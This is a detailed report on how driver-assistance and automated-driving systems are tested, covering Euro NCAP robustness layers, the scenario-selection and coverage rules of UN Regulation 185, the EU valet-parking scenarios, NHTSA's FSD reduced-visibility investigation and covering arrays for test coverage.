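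Suppose the laboratory draws the cell for 40 km/h and an impact at 25 per cent of the car's width, where the maker has predicted green. In the standard version, the dummy starts four metres from the middle of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, which takes about 2.9 seconds at a steady pace. If the laboratory draws the starting-point layer, the dummy starts three metres away and needs 2.2 seconds. If it draws the speed layer, the dummy can cover the four metres at 8 km/h, in 1.8 seconds. Both changes give the car less time to recognise that someone is crossing.

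Ten layers apply to this scenario. The details below come from the protocol and from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026).

| Layer | Change to the standard test | Result needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person, not a robot, steers and holds the speed for the last 4 seconds | As good as without the layer | Track, if drawn |
| Walking speed | 8 km/h, or 3 km/h | Not red at 8; as good as without the layer at 3 | Track, if drawn |
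| Starting point | 25% closer | Not red | Track, if drawn |
| Direction | Path turned 10° one way or 20° the other | As good as without the layer | Track, if drawn |
| Clutter | One of nine roadside layouts | Not red | Maker's data; track on request |
| Headlamp glare | Stopped oncoming car with its low beams on, at night | Not red | Maker's data; track on request |
| Type | Another type of pedestrian | Detection | Maker's data |
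| Appearance | Other colours, accessories or shape | Detection | Maker's data |
| Weather | Rain, fog, or dirt, ice or moisture | Detection | Maker's data |
| Sun glare | Low sun | Detection | Maker's data |

In the driver-input layer, the test driver may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the dummy. One clutter layout has a dark SUV parked just beyond the dummy's path, and another has a row of four bollards a metre apart. Others use a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles, or a pole of a set thickness.

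Where the table has "not red", the car can hit the dummy and still keep the points for that layer. In a test at 60 km/h, it can do this at an impact speed of up to 30 km/h. The ten layers share an eighth of a point, so each is worth 0.0125 points. Over all the pedestrian scenarios, a car that couldn't recognise people in unfamiliar clothes would lose only about 0.11 of the 60 points for frontal collisions.

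### How the layers were chosen

A working group of test laboratories, carmakers and technical experts spent three years on the scheme. According to Palao and colleagues, the group selected variations based on whether they matter in real crashes, whether they challenge current systems, and whether laboratories can repeat them reliably. The group listed the candidates in a large table, the "Crash Avoidance Mega-Matrix", with a row for each scenario and a column for each thing that might vary.

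The protocol kept most of the working draft's variables that a robot can set, and gave them numerical values. The draft had pedestrians walking up to 20 degrees off a straight crossing in either direction, which the protocol changed to 10 degrees in one direction and 20 in the other. The draft's decelerations of 2 to 6 m/s² for the braking car ahead became 4 ± 2 m/s². The protocol replaced "typical crossing scenery", such as a traffic sign or a bin, with the nine layouts with measured distances.

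Clothing, by contrast, was dropped. The draft gave "Reflective; Dark clothing" as examples for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The protocol mentions only a different appearance, "e.g., colour, accessories, shape", and the verification conditions don't include clothing. Palao and colleagues say they dropped some variations because of feasibility, repeatability or relevance, but they don't give the reason for each one. An outsider therefore can't tell whether reflective clothing was dropped because laboratories couldn't reproduce it or because too many cars would have failed. The carmakers in the group knew best which conditions are difficult for their systems, which is useful for the second criterion, but they also had an interest in which ones were tested.

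The roadside layouts draw on a Swedish research project that ran from May 2024 to August 2025 with about 3.4 million kronor of state money, according to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, presents the crash analysis. The team includes employees of Toyota, Volvo and two insurers. In their German and Swedish data, crashes in which a pedestrian crossed the path of a car going straight ahead accounted for 63 to 82 per cent of pedestrian deaths, depending on the dataset.

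The team then examined 140 such crashes one by one and found street furniture or other clutter in 124 of them. Posts were the most common, typically about 23 cm thick for street lamps, 12 cm for traffic lights and 7 cm for signs. Euro NCAP's layouts use these three poles. In about half of the crashes, something blocked the view of the pedestrian, most often a parked or stopped vehicle.

The figures support the claim that an empty test track lacks something almost always present on the road. They don't show that posts make braking systems fail, because posts stand at most crossings anyway. The team also did not pick the 140 cases at random and had no comparison group of crossings without a crash. The speed layer doesn't seem extreme, since pedestrians in reconstructed German crashes were moving at about 7 km/h on average, which is closer to the layer's 8 km/h than to the standard test's 5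 km/h.

The team did not include clothes among the crash features it looked for, so the working group had no comparable list of what people were wearing when cars hit them. This may help explain why exact dimensions were set for posts but not for jackets.

### Cones, a jacket and a dark dress

While developing the scheme, Euro NCAP tried many of the variations on four cars, which Palao and colleagues call A to D. In most of these tests, an adult dummy ran across the road from the far side. The testers added speed bumps, traffic cones, a parked car, a roadside object or a stopped oncoming vehicle. They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, made it jog on the spot or gave it a companion. They also had the car weave by about 20 or 40 centimetres. In a second set of tests, the cars approached a stationary dummy car set at various angles.

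Palao and colleagues graded each variation by whether it affected none, fewer than half, more than half, or all of a car's runs. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position caused large losses more often than changes to what the sensors detected. But some changes to what the sensors detected were critical for certain cars. The paper's examples are cones along the car's path, a parked vehicle near a crossing cyclist, and objects that partly hid a pedestrian. Under these conditions, some systems that scored well in the standard test braked far less. Palao and colleagues do not single out the jacket or the dress in their discussion.

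These trials show that the fault exists, but tests of four unnamed cars can't show how common it is. Palao and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and qualitative, and warn that it is too early to say whether perception or control matters more. They think the distinction matters little to buyers, who need to know whether the car stops. But it matters to an engineer who has to repair the fault, and to anyone who wants to know whether the same system will fail somewhere else.

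Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested only perception. They mounted a production camera and radar on a car and compared how well each tracked a dummy car with and without the layers. Darkness reduced the camera's accuracy far more than any other layer did, but hardly affected the radar. Changing the target's angle also made the camera less accurate. Most of the other layers had little effect on either sensor.

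Euro NCAP does not include darkness in its random draw. It has separate night tests for pedestrians, but for cars, motorcycles and cyclists night is only a layer, and Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's data for it unless it asks for a track test. NHTSA's night tests suggest this may do little harm when the target is a car, but it may matter more for cyclists, who are much smaller targets.

Perez and colleagues also expect makers to meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the control software, a one-off cost, rather than by fitting better sensors to every car. That makes it cheap to improve a car, but it could also make it cheap to tune one to the new list. Euro NCAP had published the list by March 2025, when it issued the first version of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025). Because the list is public, makers can still tune to it, but the random draw makes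 this harder because they have to prepare for the whole list.

A maker could also pass by having its cars brake for anything that might be a person. Drivers already complain about oversensitive systems, and Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that Euro NCAP made several of its 2026 changes in response. Petersson and colleagues say that anyone adding clutter to a test should also consider false alarms. But every pedestrian clutter layout includes a person about to be hit, so a car that braked for every bollard would do well.

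### Three clips from the maker

For clothing, weather and sun glare, the maker supplies the evidence. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, for every layer and kind of road user that the maker claims. The clips must show the system classifying the road user correctly. The maker also declares that the car would respond as it does in the standard test. Euro NCAP also asks how far the maker's test vehicles drove, in what conditions, and how often the system detected what it should.

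Those figures would be the most useful part, but makers can leave a field blank if they consider the information commercially sensitive. The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* allows this, while the October 2025 version did not mention blank fields. Euro NCAP also says in the new version that it does not intend to measure makers against set figures or compare them with each other. It wants to know whether they made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to check their systems. The new version is stricter in one respect, because makers must now give a technical explanation, with evidence, if performance drops in these conditions.

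Three clips that the maker has picked can't show how often the system fails, as a sample from real use could. A system that recognised people in reflective clothing only one time in ten would produce three good clips from about thirty encounters. So a maker whose cars failed with reflective strips, as two cars did in the IIHS clothing experiment, could still submit a complete set of clips.

There is a serious argument against varying clothing in track tests. Perez and colleagues did not test appearance because makers train their sensors on real people and vehicles, while a track test uses artificial ones. Engineers designed the standard dummy to look right to cameras and radar. If a laboratory changes its clothes, the sensors may no longer classify it as a person, so a failure might be due to the dummy rather than the car. This could explain part of the IIHS result. However, one of the IIHS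 cars stopped for nearly every outfit, so at least some systems can recognize a re-dressed dummy as a person. A laboratory could check the other systems by parking the car and showing its sensors a real person in the same clothes. Perez and colleagues expect, from earlier research, that appearance and weather will affect perception significantly, which is a reason to look for a workable track test.

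Palao and colleagues concede that this reliance on makers leaves the programme "not fully independent" for these layers. They call the reliance a transitional measure that reflects current technical limits, and say Euro NCAP is looking for ways to depend less on makers' data. They also accept that a car with limited robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating, since the layers carry only about a tenth of the points. They expect later versions to give the layers more weight.

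The next major revision is due in 2029. Euro NCAP plans to add layers to the low-speed tests and to have manufacturers declare the ranges of speed, angle and impact point within which their systems work. It would then check large numbers of combinations within those ranges, along with changes in light or weather. The present scheme adds one layer at a time, so it can't reveal a fault that appears only when, say, a fast walker and a parked van are combined. No laboratory could physically test all those combinations, and Palao and colleagues expect to need simulation and tests on real roads. Petersson and colleagues caution that simulating what a camera or radar picks up requires very detailed sensor models, which are still in development. A follow-up project, Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 3 (VERDAS 3)*, covers both physical and virtual methods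 and runs until December 2027.

Petersson and colleagues report that China's rating programme will make a similar update in 2027. They question how much of the European list will apply there, because each programme has to be based on local crashes, roads and traffic rules.

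## Choosing scenarios for automated driving under the 2026 UN rules

NHTSA and Euro NCAP could each write out their tests of automatic braking because the system has only one job. An *automated driving system* (ADS) does all the driving for at least part of a trip, so it has to deal with whatever happens on the road. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such systems. The rules rely less on fixed tests than on evidence from the manufacturer, which chooses the situations in which to test its system and then argues from the results that the system is safe enough.

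### From one sentence to 693 tests

A manufacturer first declares the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it says its system can work. For a motorway system, these might be roads with a central barrier, speeds up to 130 km/h, day or night, and rain but not snow or fog. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, sorts conditions into scenery (roads and junctions), the environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (mainly other traffic).

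The ODD affects which variables count as nuisances. If the ODD includes fog, the car should drive safely whether or not there is fog. If the maker leaves fog out, the car doesn't have to drive in it, but it still has to recognise the fog and either stop safely or hand control back to a driver. So excluding a condition replaces one test with another. The US braking standard is more lenient, since it lets a system do nothing in fog.

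Within the ODD, engineers describe *scenarios*, which are traffic situations with their participants, movements and surroundings. They usually do this in three stages. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "on a motorway, a slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead". A *logical scenario* gives each quantity a range. A *concrete scenario* picks one value from every range, so that a laboratory or a simulator can run it.

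Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the engineers choose these ranges for the car that cuts in:

| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car reaches the lane marking | 10–60 m | 5 m | 11 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0–40 km/h | 5 km/h | 9 |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.5–2 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 7 |

That makes 11 × 9 × 7 = 693 concrete tests. At 15 minutes each, they would take about a month of working days on a test track. Halving each step size raises the number to 4,641, which is why makers run most such tests in simulation.

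No car could pass all 693. If a car closes in at *v* metres per second, responds after *t* seconds and then brakes at *a* m/s², it needs a gap of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to avoid a collision, provided that the car ahead holds its speed. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a speed difference of 40 km/h calls for 14.4 metres, so a 10-metre gap is too short. On these assumptions 14 of the 693 collisions are unavoidable. For a driver who takes 1.1 seconds to respond, the number is 49.

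The choice of response time therefore determines whether a system may fail 35 of these tests. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) reports that the UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human. A July 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of UN vehicle documents, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that comparison.

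The three parameters in the table are not really nuisance variables, because a car should brake harder when the gap is smaller. The nuisance variables are things like the other car's colour or a low sun behind it, and a logical scenario leaves them out unless someone adds them. PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, used a description in six layers that prompts engineers to consider more than the traffic:

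| Layer | What it describes | Possible entry for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and surface | Three lanes, slight bend, wet |
| 2 | Roadside structures and signs | Steel barrier |
| 3 | Temporary changes | Yellow roadworks markings over white ones |
| 4 | Movable objects | The car that cuts in |
| 5 | Light and weather | Low sun |
| 6 | Digital information | Map with an old speed limit |

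All three parameters belong to layer 4. Adding three kinds of light and three kinds of weather from layer 5 would turn 693 tests into 6,237, so testers look for ways to cover combinations without running every one. Engineers must also decide which details to include in each layer. A pedestrian's reflective strips would belong in layer 4 as a detail of an object, but an engineer could easily fill in that layer without mentioning clothes.

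The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends making scenarios as simple as possible, so that testers can cover them, but not so simple that they omit something that affects the hazard. It adds that two of the car industry's main safety standards, ISO 26262 and the first edition of ISO 21448, gave no clear guidance on how to do this. A newer standard, ISO 34502, describes the whole process of scenario-based evaluation. It groups the causes of danger into problems of perception (such as glare), traffic (such as a cut-in) and vehicle control (such as a gust of wind). However, BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* says that ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse.

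### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when glare from the sun blinds a working camera. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can analyse the known hazardous scenarios, change the design and test it again. They also have to search for the unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving on public roads or running random simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

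Searching for hazards by driving on roads takes a long time. If a hazard turns up on average once in a million kilometres, a test fleet that drives a million kilometres has a 37 per cent chance of never meeting it. After three million, the chance is still 5 per cent. This calculation assumes the fleet drives in the same conditions as future customers.

Scenarios that engineers extract from recorded driving have the same limitation. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Answering that requires a description of the ODD that doesn't come from the same recordings, because otherwise the description will have the same gaps as the data.

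### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two instruments on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185, which takes effect in January 2027, is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the US all supported the rules.

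Both instruments centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must meet. In a session report that accompanies UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass marks.

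A manufacturer must test in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others. A manufacturer might simulate all 693 cut-ins, then repeat twenty on a track to check that the simulated car brakes like the real one. Driving in real traffic then shows whether other drivers cut in the way they do in the simulation. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how its vehicles perform, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder.

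Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on choosing scenarios. The company sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading of the rules, but the quoted wording is still useful. The maker must describe how it finds nominal, critical and failure scenarios. For the cut-in, a nominal scenario could be a car merging with plenty of room, a critical one a car merging 15 metres ahead, and a failure scenario the loss of a sensor during the merge. The maker must also explain its selection and set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

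So the maker chooses the scenarios, how to measure whether they are enough, and the target score. The assessor, who works for the approval authority or a technical service it appoints, then judges whether the combined results from the three environments support the safety case. The evidence must give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edges of the ODD. The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes do not specify how much coverage is reasonable.

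The quoted paragraphs imply that a mileage total can't replace an account of which conditions the car encountered. Foretellix also makes a stronger claim, that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. None of the quoted paragraphs supports this, and road testing is one of the three required environments.

The regulation defines coverage as the degree to which the scenarios include the driving situations needed to validate its requirements. This is broader than the share of a stated list that the scenarios include, and harder to calculate, because someone must first decide which situations are needed. But it allows an assessor to object that the list is too short.

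Simulations can also leave out nuisance variables. If a simulator doesn't reproduce the effect of low sun on a camera, even a million simulated cut-ins won't show how the system handles glare. The UN rules require makers to show that their simulations are credible. An amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote, would have also required documentation of the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. That documentation could be as useful to an assessor as the test results, because it would show which conditions the maker could not have tested in simulation.

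### What an assessor may add

Regulation 185 also provides for *confirmatory tests*, which the assessor uses to check the maker's evidence. The regulation leaves some room for interpretation about what an assessor may demand, and experts from governments and industry have been working this out in a separate guidance document.

On 27 April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed that the guidance give assessors an explicit right to request more tests. Under the proposal, *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), an assessor could identify situations missing from the maker's evidence and request tests of them. The assessor could also request variations in starting conditions, parameter ranges or the environment, inside the ODD, at its edges or outside it. In the cut-in example, the assessor could request a test with a low sun, or one with a gap of 8 metres if the smallest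 gap the maker had tested was 10.

The proposal limits this right by requiring that the extra tests follow protocols both sides agree on, and that the variations be reasonable and within the abilities of the maker's tools. The maker would therefore know about an extra test before running it, unlike a carmaker that has to wait for Euro NCAP's random draw. If the maker's simulator couldn't produce glare, the assessor might have to press for a track test instead.

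In a related proposal two days earlier, SAE wanted the guidance to say that confirmatory tests check whether the maker's testing is "accurate" rather than "trustworthy". The change matters because a maker can report every result accurately and still have tested the wrong things. If confirmatory tests check only accuracy, the assessor has to find the missing scenarios earlier, while reviewing the maker's evidence, and SAE's wording gives the assessor that task.

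In its proposal of 30 April, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission concentrated on how to judge coverage. It listed four things to consider together: the operating environment, the driving skills the system needs, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of them can robustly document coverage on its own.

Suppose the operational design domain has four kinds of weather and the system needs five skills, such as changing lanes and responding to a cut-in. Five tests can include every kind of weather and every skill at least once, so a maker could report 100 per cent on both. But those tests cover only five of the 20 pairs of weather and skill, so the car may never have faced a cut-in in fog. The Commission also asks for the interdependencies between its four items, which would expose that gap.

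In another proposal from the same day, the Commission said that assessors may base confirmatory tests on the ODD and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation. Simulation saves time, but an assessor who uses the maker's own simulator will miss whatever it fails to model. A third proposal encouraged makers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. Without those references, an assessor has less basis for checking a maker's claim that its sample was big enough.

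The SAE and Commission proposals are compatible because one concerns who can fill a gap and the other how to find it. Experts worked through nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July, and the latest version of the guidance is dated 18 September 2026. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it covers test environments, safety cases and monitoring after sale, but the summary doesn't show whether either proposal's wording was kept. Under the official timetable in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum was to consider that version in November, with possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation 185 will therefore apply for some weeks before its guidance is final.

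UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a further proposal from the summer, covers what happens if a car appears to fail a confirmatory test. The assessor sends the results to the maker, which repeats the test. If the maker gets the same result, it must develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This procedure is sensible when a track test was faulty, but it gives the maker a say in whether a failure counts.

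Britain has since pointed out that the regulation requires assessors to check some things that no requirement covers, and that some requirements have no matching check. A second round of drafting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments.

### The EU's list for valet parking

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts a limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. In return, it adds a list of test scenarios.

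The EU rules are more explicit than the UN rules about who chooses the scenarios. The regulation lists the basic scenarios, and the maker selects the ones that fit its ODD. The approval authority can then require the car to go through additional scenarios within the ODD. The authority also sets the pass criteria. It doesn't need to agree a protocol with the maker first, whereas SAE's proposal for the UN guidance would require this.

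In one of the listed tests, the tester places an object in the car's path in eight locations where applicable, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the top of a ramp. Another uses objects that are hard for the car's sensors, for instance because they are reflective, have a very uniform surface or barely stand out from the background. The tester places these at random in the car's path. This regulation therefore varies an object's appearance on purpose. The US standard does not do this for clothing, and Euro NCAP leaves it to the maker's video clips. The regulation names the property that matters instead of specifying measured fabrics, and the tester finds an object that has it. Two laboratories may therefore pick different objects and get different results.

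One weakness of the list is the size of the object in the ramp and curve tests. The regulation defines this "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. On a literal reading, a manufacturer whose car can't detect a crawling toddler could specify a larger child and pass. An authority could prevent this by adding a scenario with a toddler, but someone there would have to think of it.

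A list of scenarios also suits valet parking better than most driving, because speeds are low, the area is limited and the car can nearly always stop. The EU therefore requires the car to avoid colliding with anything that crosses, cuts into or stands in its path ahead. No regulator could require that on a motorway, as the cut-in example shows.

### Should the maker hold the list?

One argument for letting manufacturers choose the scenarios is that they know which sensors their cars have and where earlier versions failed, so they can aim tests at likely weaknesses that an outsider would take years to find. Operational design domains also differ so much that one list of scenarios could hardly serve both a parking system and a robotaxi. And manufacturers can tune their systems to a published list, as Euro NCAP found with its old braking tests.

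A maker can tune a system to its own list of scenarios even more easily than to a regulator's, because it sees its own list first. This weakens the tuning argument against a regulator's list. Drawing scenarios at random, as Euro NCAP does, makes tuning harder, but only if someone other than the maker draws them.

A maker's engineers who know that a camera struggles in low sun can add that condition to the tests or leave it out. They need not be dishonest to leave it out. With a launch date approaching and thousands of scenarios to run, it is tempting to put off one that will probably go badly and that nobody has asked for.

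An omission of this kind can even raise the coverage figure. Suppose a maker lists each of its 693 cut-ins in clear weather, rain and low sun, for a total of 2,079 tests, and runs all but the low-sun ones. Its coverage is 67 per cent. If it deletes low sun from the list, coverage rises to 100 per cent, although the car has done the same tests. A regulator therefore can't compare one maker's 95 per cent coverage with another's 99 per cent without comparing their lists.

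It is probably best for the maker to write the main list and for the assessor to add conditions from other sources, such as crash records and failures in other makers' cars. The EU's parking rules already allow this. Under Regulation 185, it will depend on the final guidance and on whether authorities employ people who know enough to notice missing conditions.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver must supervise it, so it counts as driver assistance, which Regulation 185 doesn't cover. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

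By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), explains that Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies only on cameras. The company added software meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

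Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also announced a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

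We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in poor visibility, or whether it does worse than human drivers, who also crash when the sun blinds them. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher. In July the agency asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD and with other driving modes. That would help it estimate a crash rate, but it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in glare or fog.

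NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) calls these conditions "relatively common", and any list based on the PEGASUS layers or ISO 34503 could include them under weather and light. The crashes suggested that the system could not reliably detect when it had reached the limits of its own vision. The UN rules call for makers to test this ability at the edge of an ODD.

The public doesn't know how thoroughly Tesla tested this. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work in reduced visibility from before and after it removed radar, and for the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek.

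The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and has reached the engineering analysis stage. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this stage as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. In early December 2026, the investigation was still open and NHTSA had not announced a recall over the defect.

For automated systems, the UN rules rely on monitoring after sale to find such problems sooner. FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the "true test" will be experience on the road. The European Commission has tested warning signs that could reveal danger before a crash, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead worked best, ranking a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

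An automated car would usually measure its distance to the vehicle ahead with its own sensors. If it never detects that vehicle, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes, it has no distance to record, and its data may show an empty road at the dangerous moment. Monitoring therefore also needs evidence from outside the system, such as crash reports or a separate check of the video. The UN working party's draft priorities for 2027 include rules for exchanging information about scenarios, which could let a manufacturer test its cars in conditions where another manufacturer's car crashed, such as low sun.

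## Coverage criteria for combinations of factors and for neural networks

UN Regulation 185 calls for "reasonable coverage" of an operational design domain (ODD), and engineers have two main ways to measure that coverage. They can count how many combinations of listed conditions a test includes, or how many internal parts of a neural network the test activates.

### Every pair in fifteen runs

Suppose someone testing pedestrian braking lists ten factors with three levels each, such as clothing (dark, pale or reflective), light (night, dusk or day) and walking speed (slow, normal or fast). That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing them all at 15 minutes each would take more than seven years of working days.

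However, if a fault needs only two conditions, such as reflective clothing at dusk, any run that includes both can reveal it. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with three levels per factor, each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels. That makes only 405 combinations to test, and each run covers 45 of them.

A *covering array* is a list of runs in which every pair of levels appears at least once. In this one, the letters A to J stand for the ten factors and the digits for their levels:

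| Run | A B C | D E F | G H I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 | 3 3 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 3 3 | 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 2 2 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | any |
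| 11 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | any |
| 12 | 2 1 3 | 2 1 3 | 2 1 3 | any |
| 13 | 2 3 1 | 2 3 1 | 2 3 1 | any |
| 14 | 3 1 2 | 3 1 2 | 3 1 2 | any |
| 15 | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 | any |

The first nine runs contain all nine pairs of levels for any two factors from different groups, such as A and D. In these runs, factors in the same group always have equal levels. The last six runs add the unequal pairs by going through the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3. The whole set takes less than four hours.

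Nine runs can cover every pair of levels exactly once for up to four three-level factors, but more factors require more runs. The mathematician Charlie Colbourn's tables of the smallest known arrays list 14 runs for ten three-level factors. NIST notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, except for pairs of two-level factors. NIST also publishes ready-made arrays, though these are often larger than the best known ones. The number of runs grows slowly as factors are added. Twenty factors with five levels each make about 95 trillion combinations, but 45 runs can cover every pair.

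If the car fails run 12, any of the 45 pairs in that run could be the cause. The tester can rule out the pairs that also appear in runs the car passed, then test the rest separately. This works only if a bad pair always causes a failure. If it causes one only half the time, the car can pass a run that contains it, so the tester has to repeat runs.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering every pair makes sense only if most failures depend on at most two conditions. One medical device, for example, failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing all pairs would have caught this failure, which testing each setting separately could have missed.

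Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures in several kinds of software. In a NASA database project, about two-thirds of the failures needed only one condition, 93 per cent needed at most two, and 98 per cent needed at most three. They argue that if no fault needs more than *n* conditions, testing every combination of *n* conditions is effectively as good as testing every possible combination, as long as the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that across thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved no more than six variables.

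The 15 runs above can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible combinations of three levels, so at least 44 per cent go untested. Covering every combination of six levels would take at least 3⁶ = 729 runs.

It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to trained models. It comes from programs that people wrote, in which one or two explicit conditions often trigger a fault, such as "if the altitude is 0 and the flow is below 2.2". A trained network has no such conditions in its code and instead adds up many weak signals from a picture, so it may miss one pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk and detect another. Driving also depends on sequences of events, which Kuhn and colleagues exclude from their argument. The IIHS clothing experiment offers a little support for applying the evidence to trained models, since reflective strips alone were enough to make two cars fail and the Honda's best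 result needed only a pair of conditions. But IIHS varied little besides clothing and light, so it could hardly have found a fault that needed four conditions.

### Measuring tests that already exist

Testers often start with runs or recordings they already have. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some share of the pairs, triples and larger combinations, even if nobody designed it to.

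The four outfits, three levels of road lighting and two headlamp settings in the IIHS experiment make 26 pairs of settings and 24 full combinations. Because IIHS used high beams with only one outfit, at one light level, it covered 21 of the 26 pairs (81 per cent) and 13 of the 24 full combinations (54 per cent). All five missing pairs involve high beams, so the experiment did not test whether cars detect reflective strips with high beams on.

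The same calculation works on training data. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), Lanus, Freeman and two NIST researchers, Kuhn and Kacker, compare data sets by the combinations that occur in one and never in the other. For example, a pedestrian detector's training pictures might include dark coats and dusk, but never together. If pictures from the city where the car will drive contain that pair, the comparison reveals the gap before anyone tests the car. The four researchers proposed using the comparison to predict how well a model trained on one data set will perform on another. Someone must first label the clothing and light in every picture, though, and the comparison ignores anything that isn't labeled.

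### What aviation asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes close to requiring a covering array. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) deals with AI that assists people or works with them. EASA expects a company seeking approval to show that its test data cover the whole ODD, and to evaluate the trained model over "all pairs of ODD parameters". One suggested method is to divide each parameter's range into steps, which splits the ODD into boxes, and count the data points in each box.

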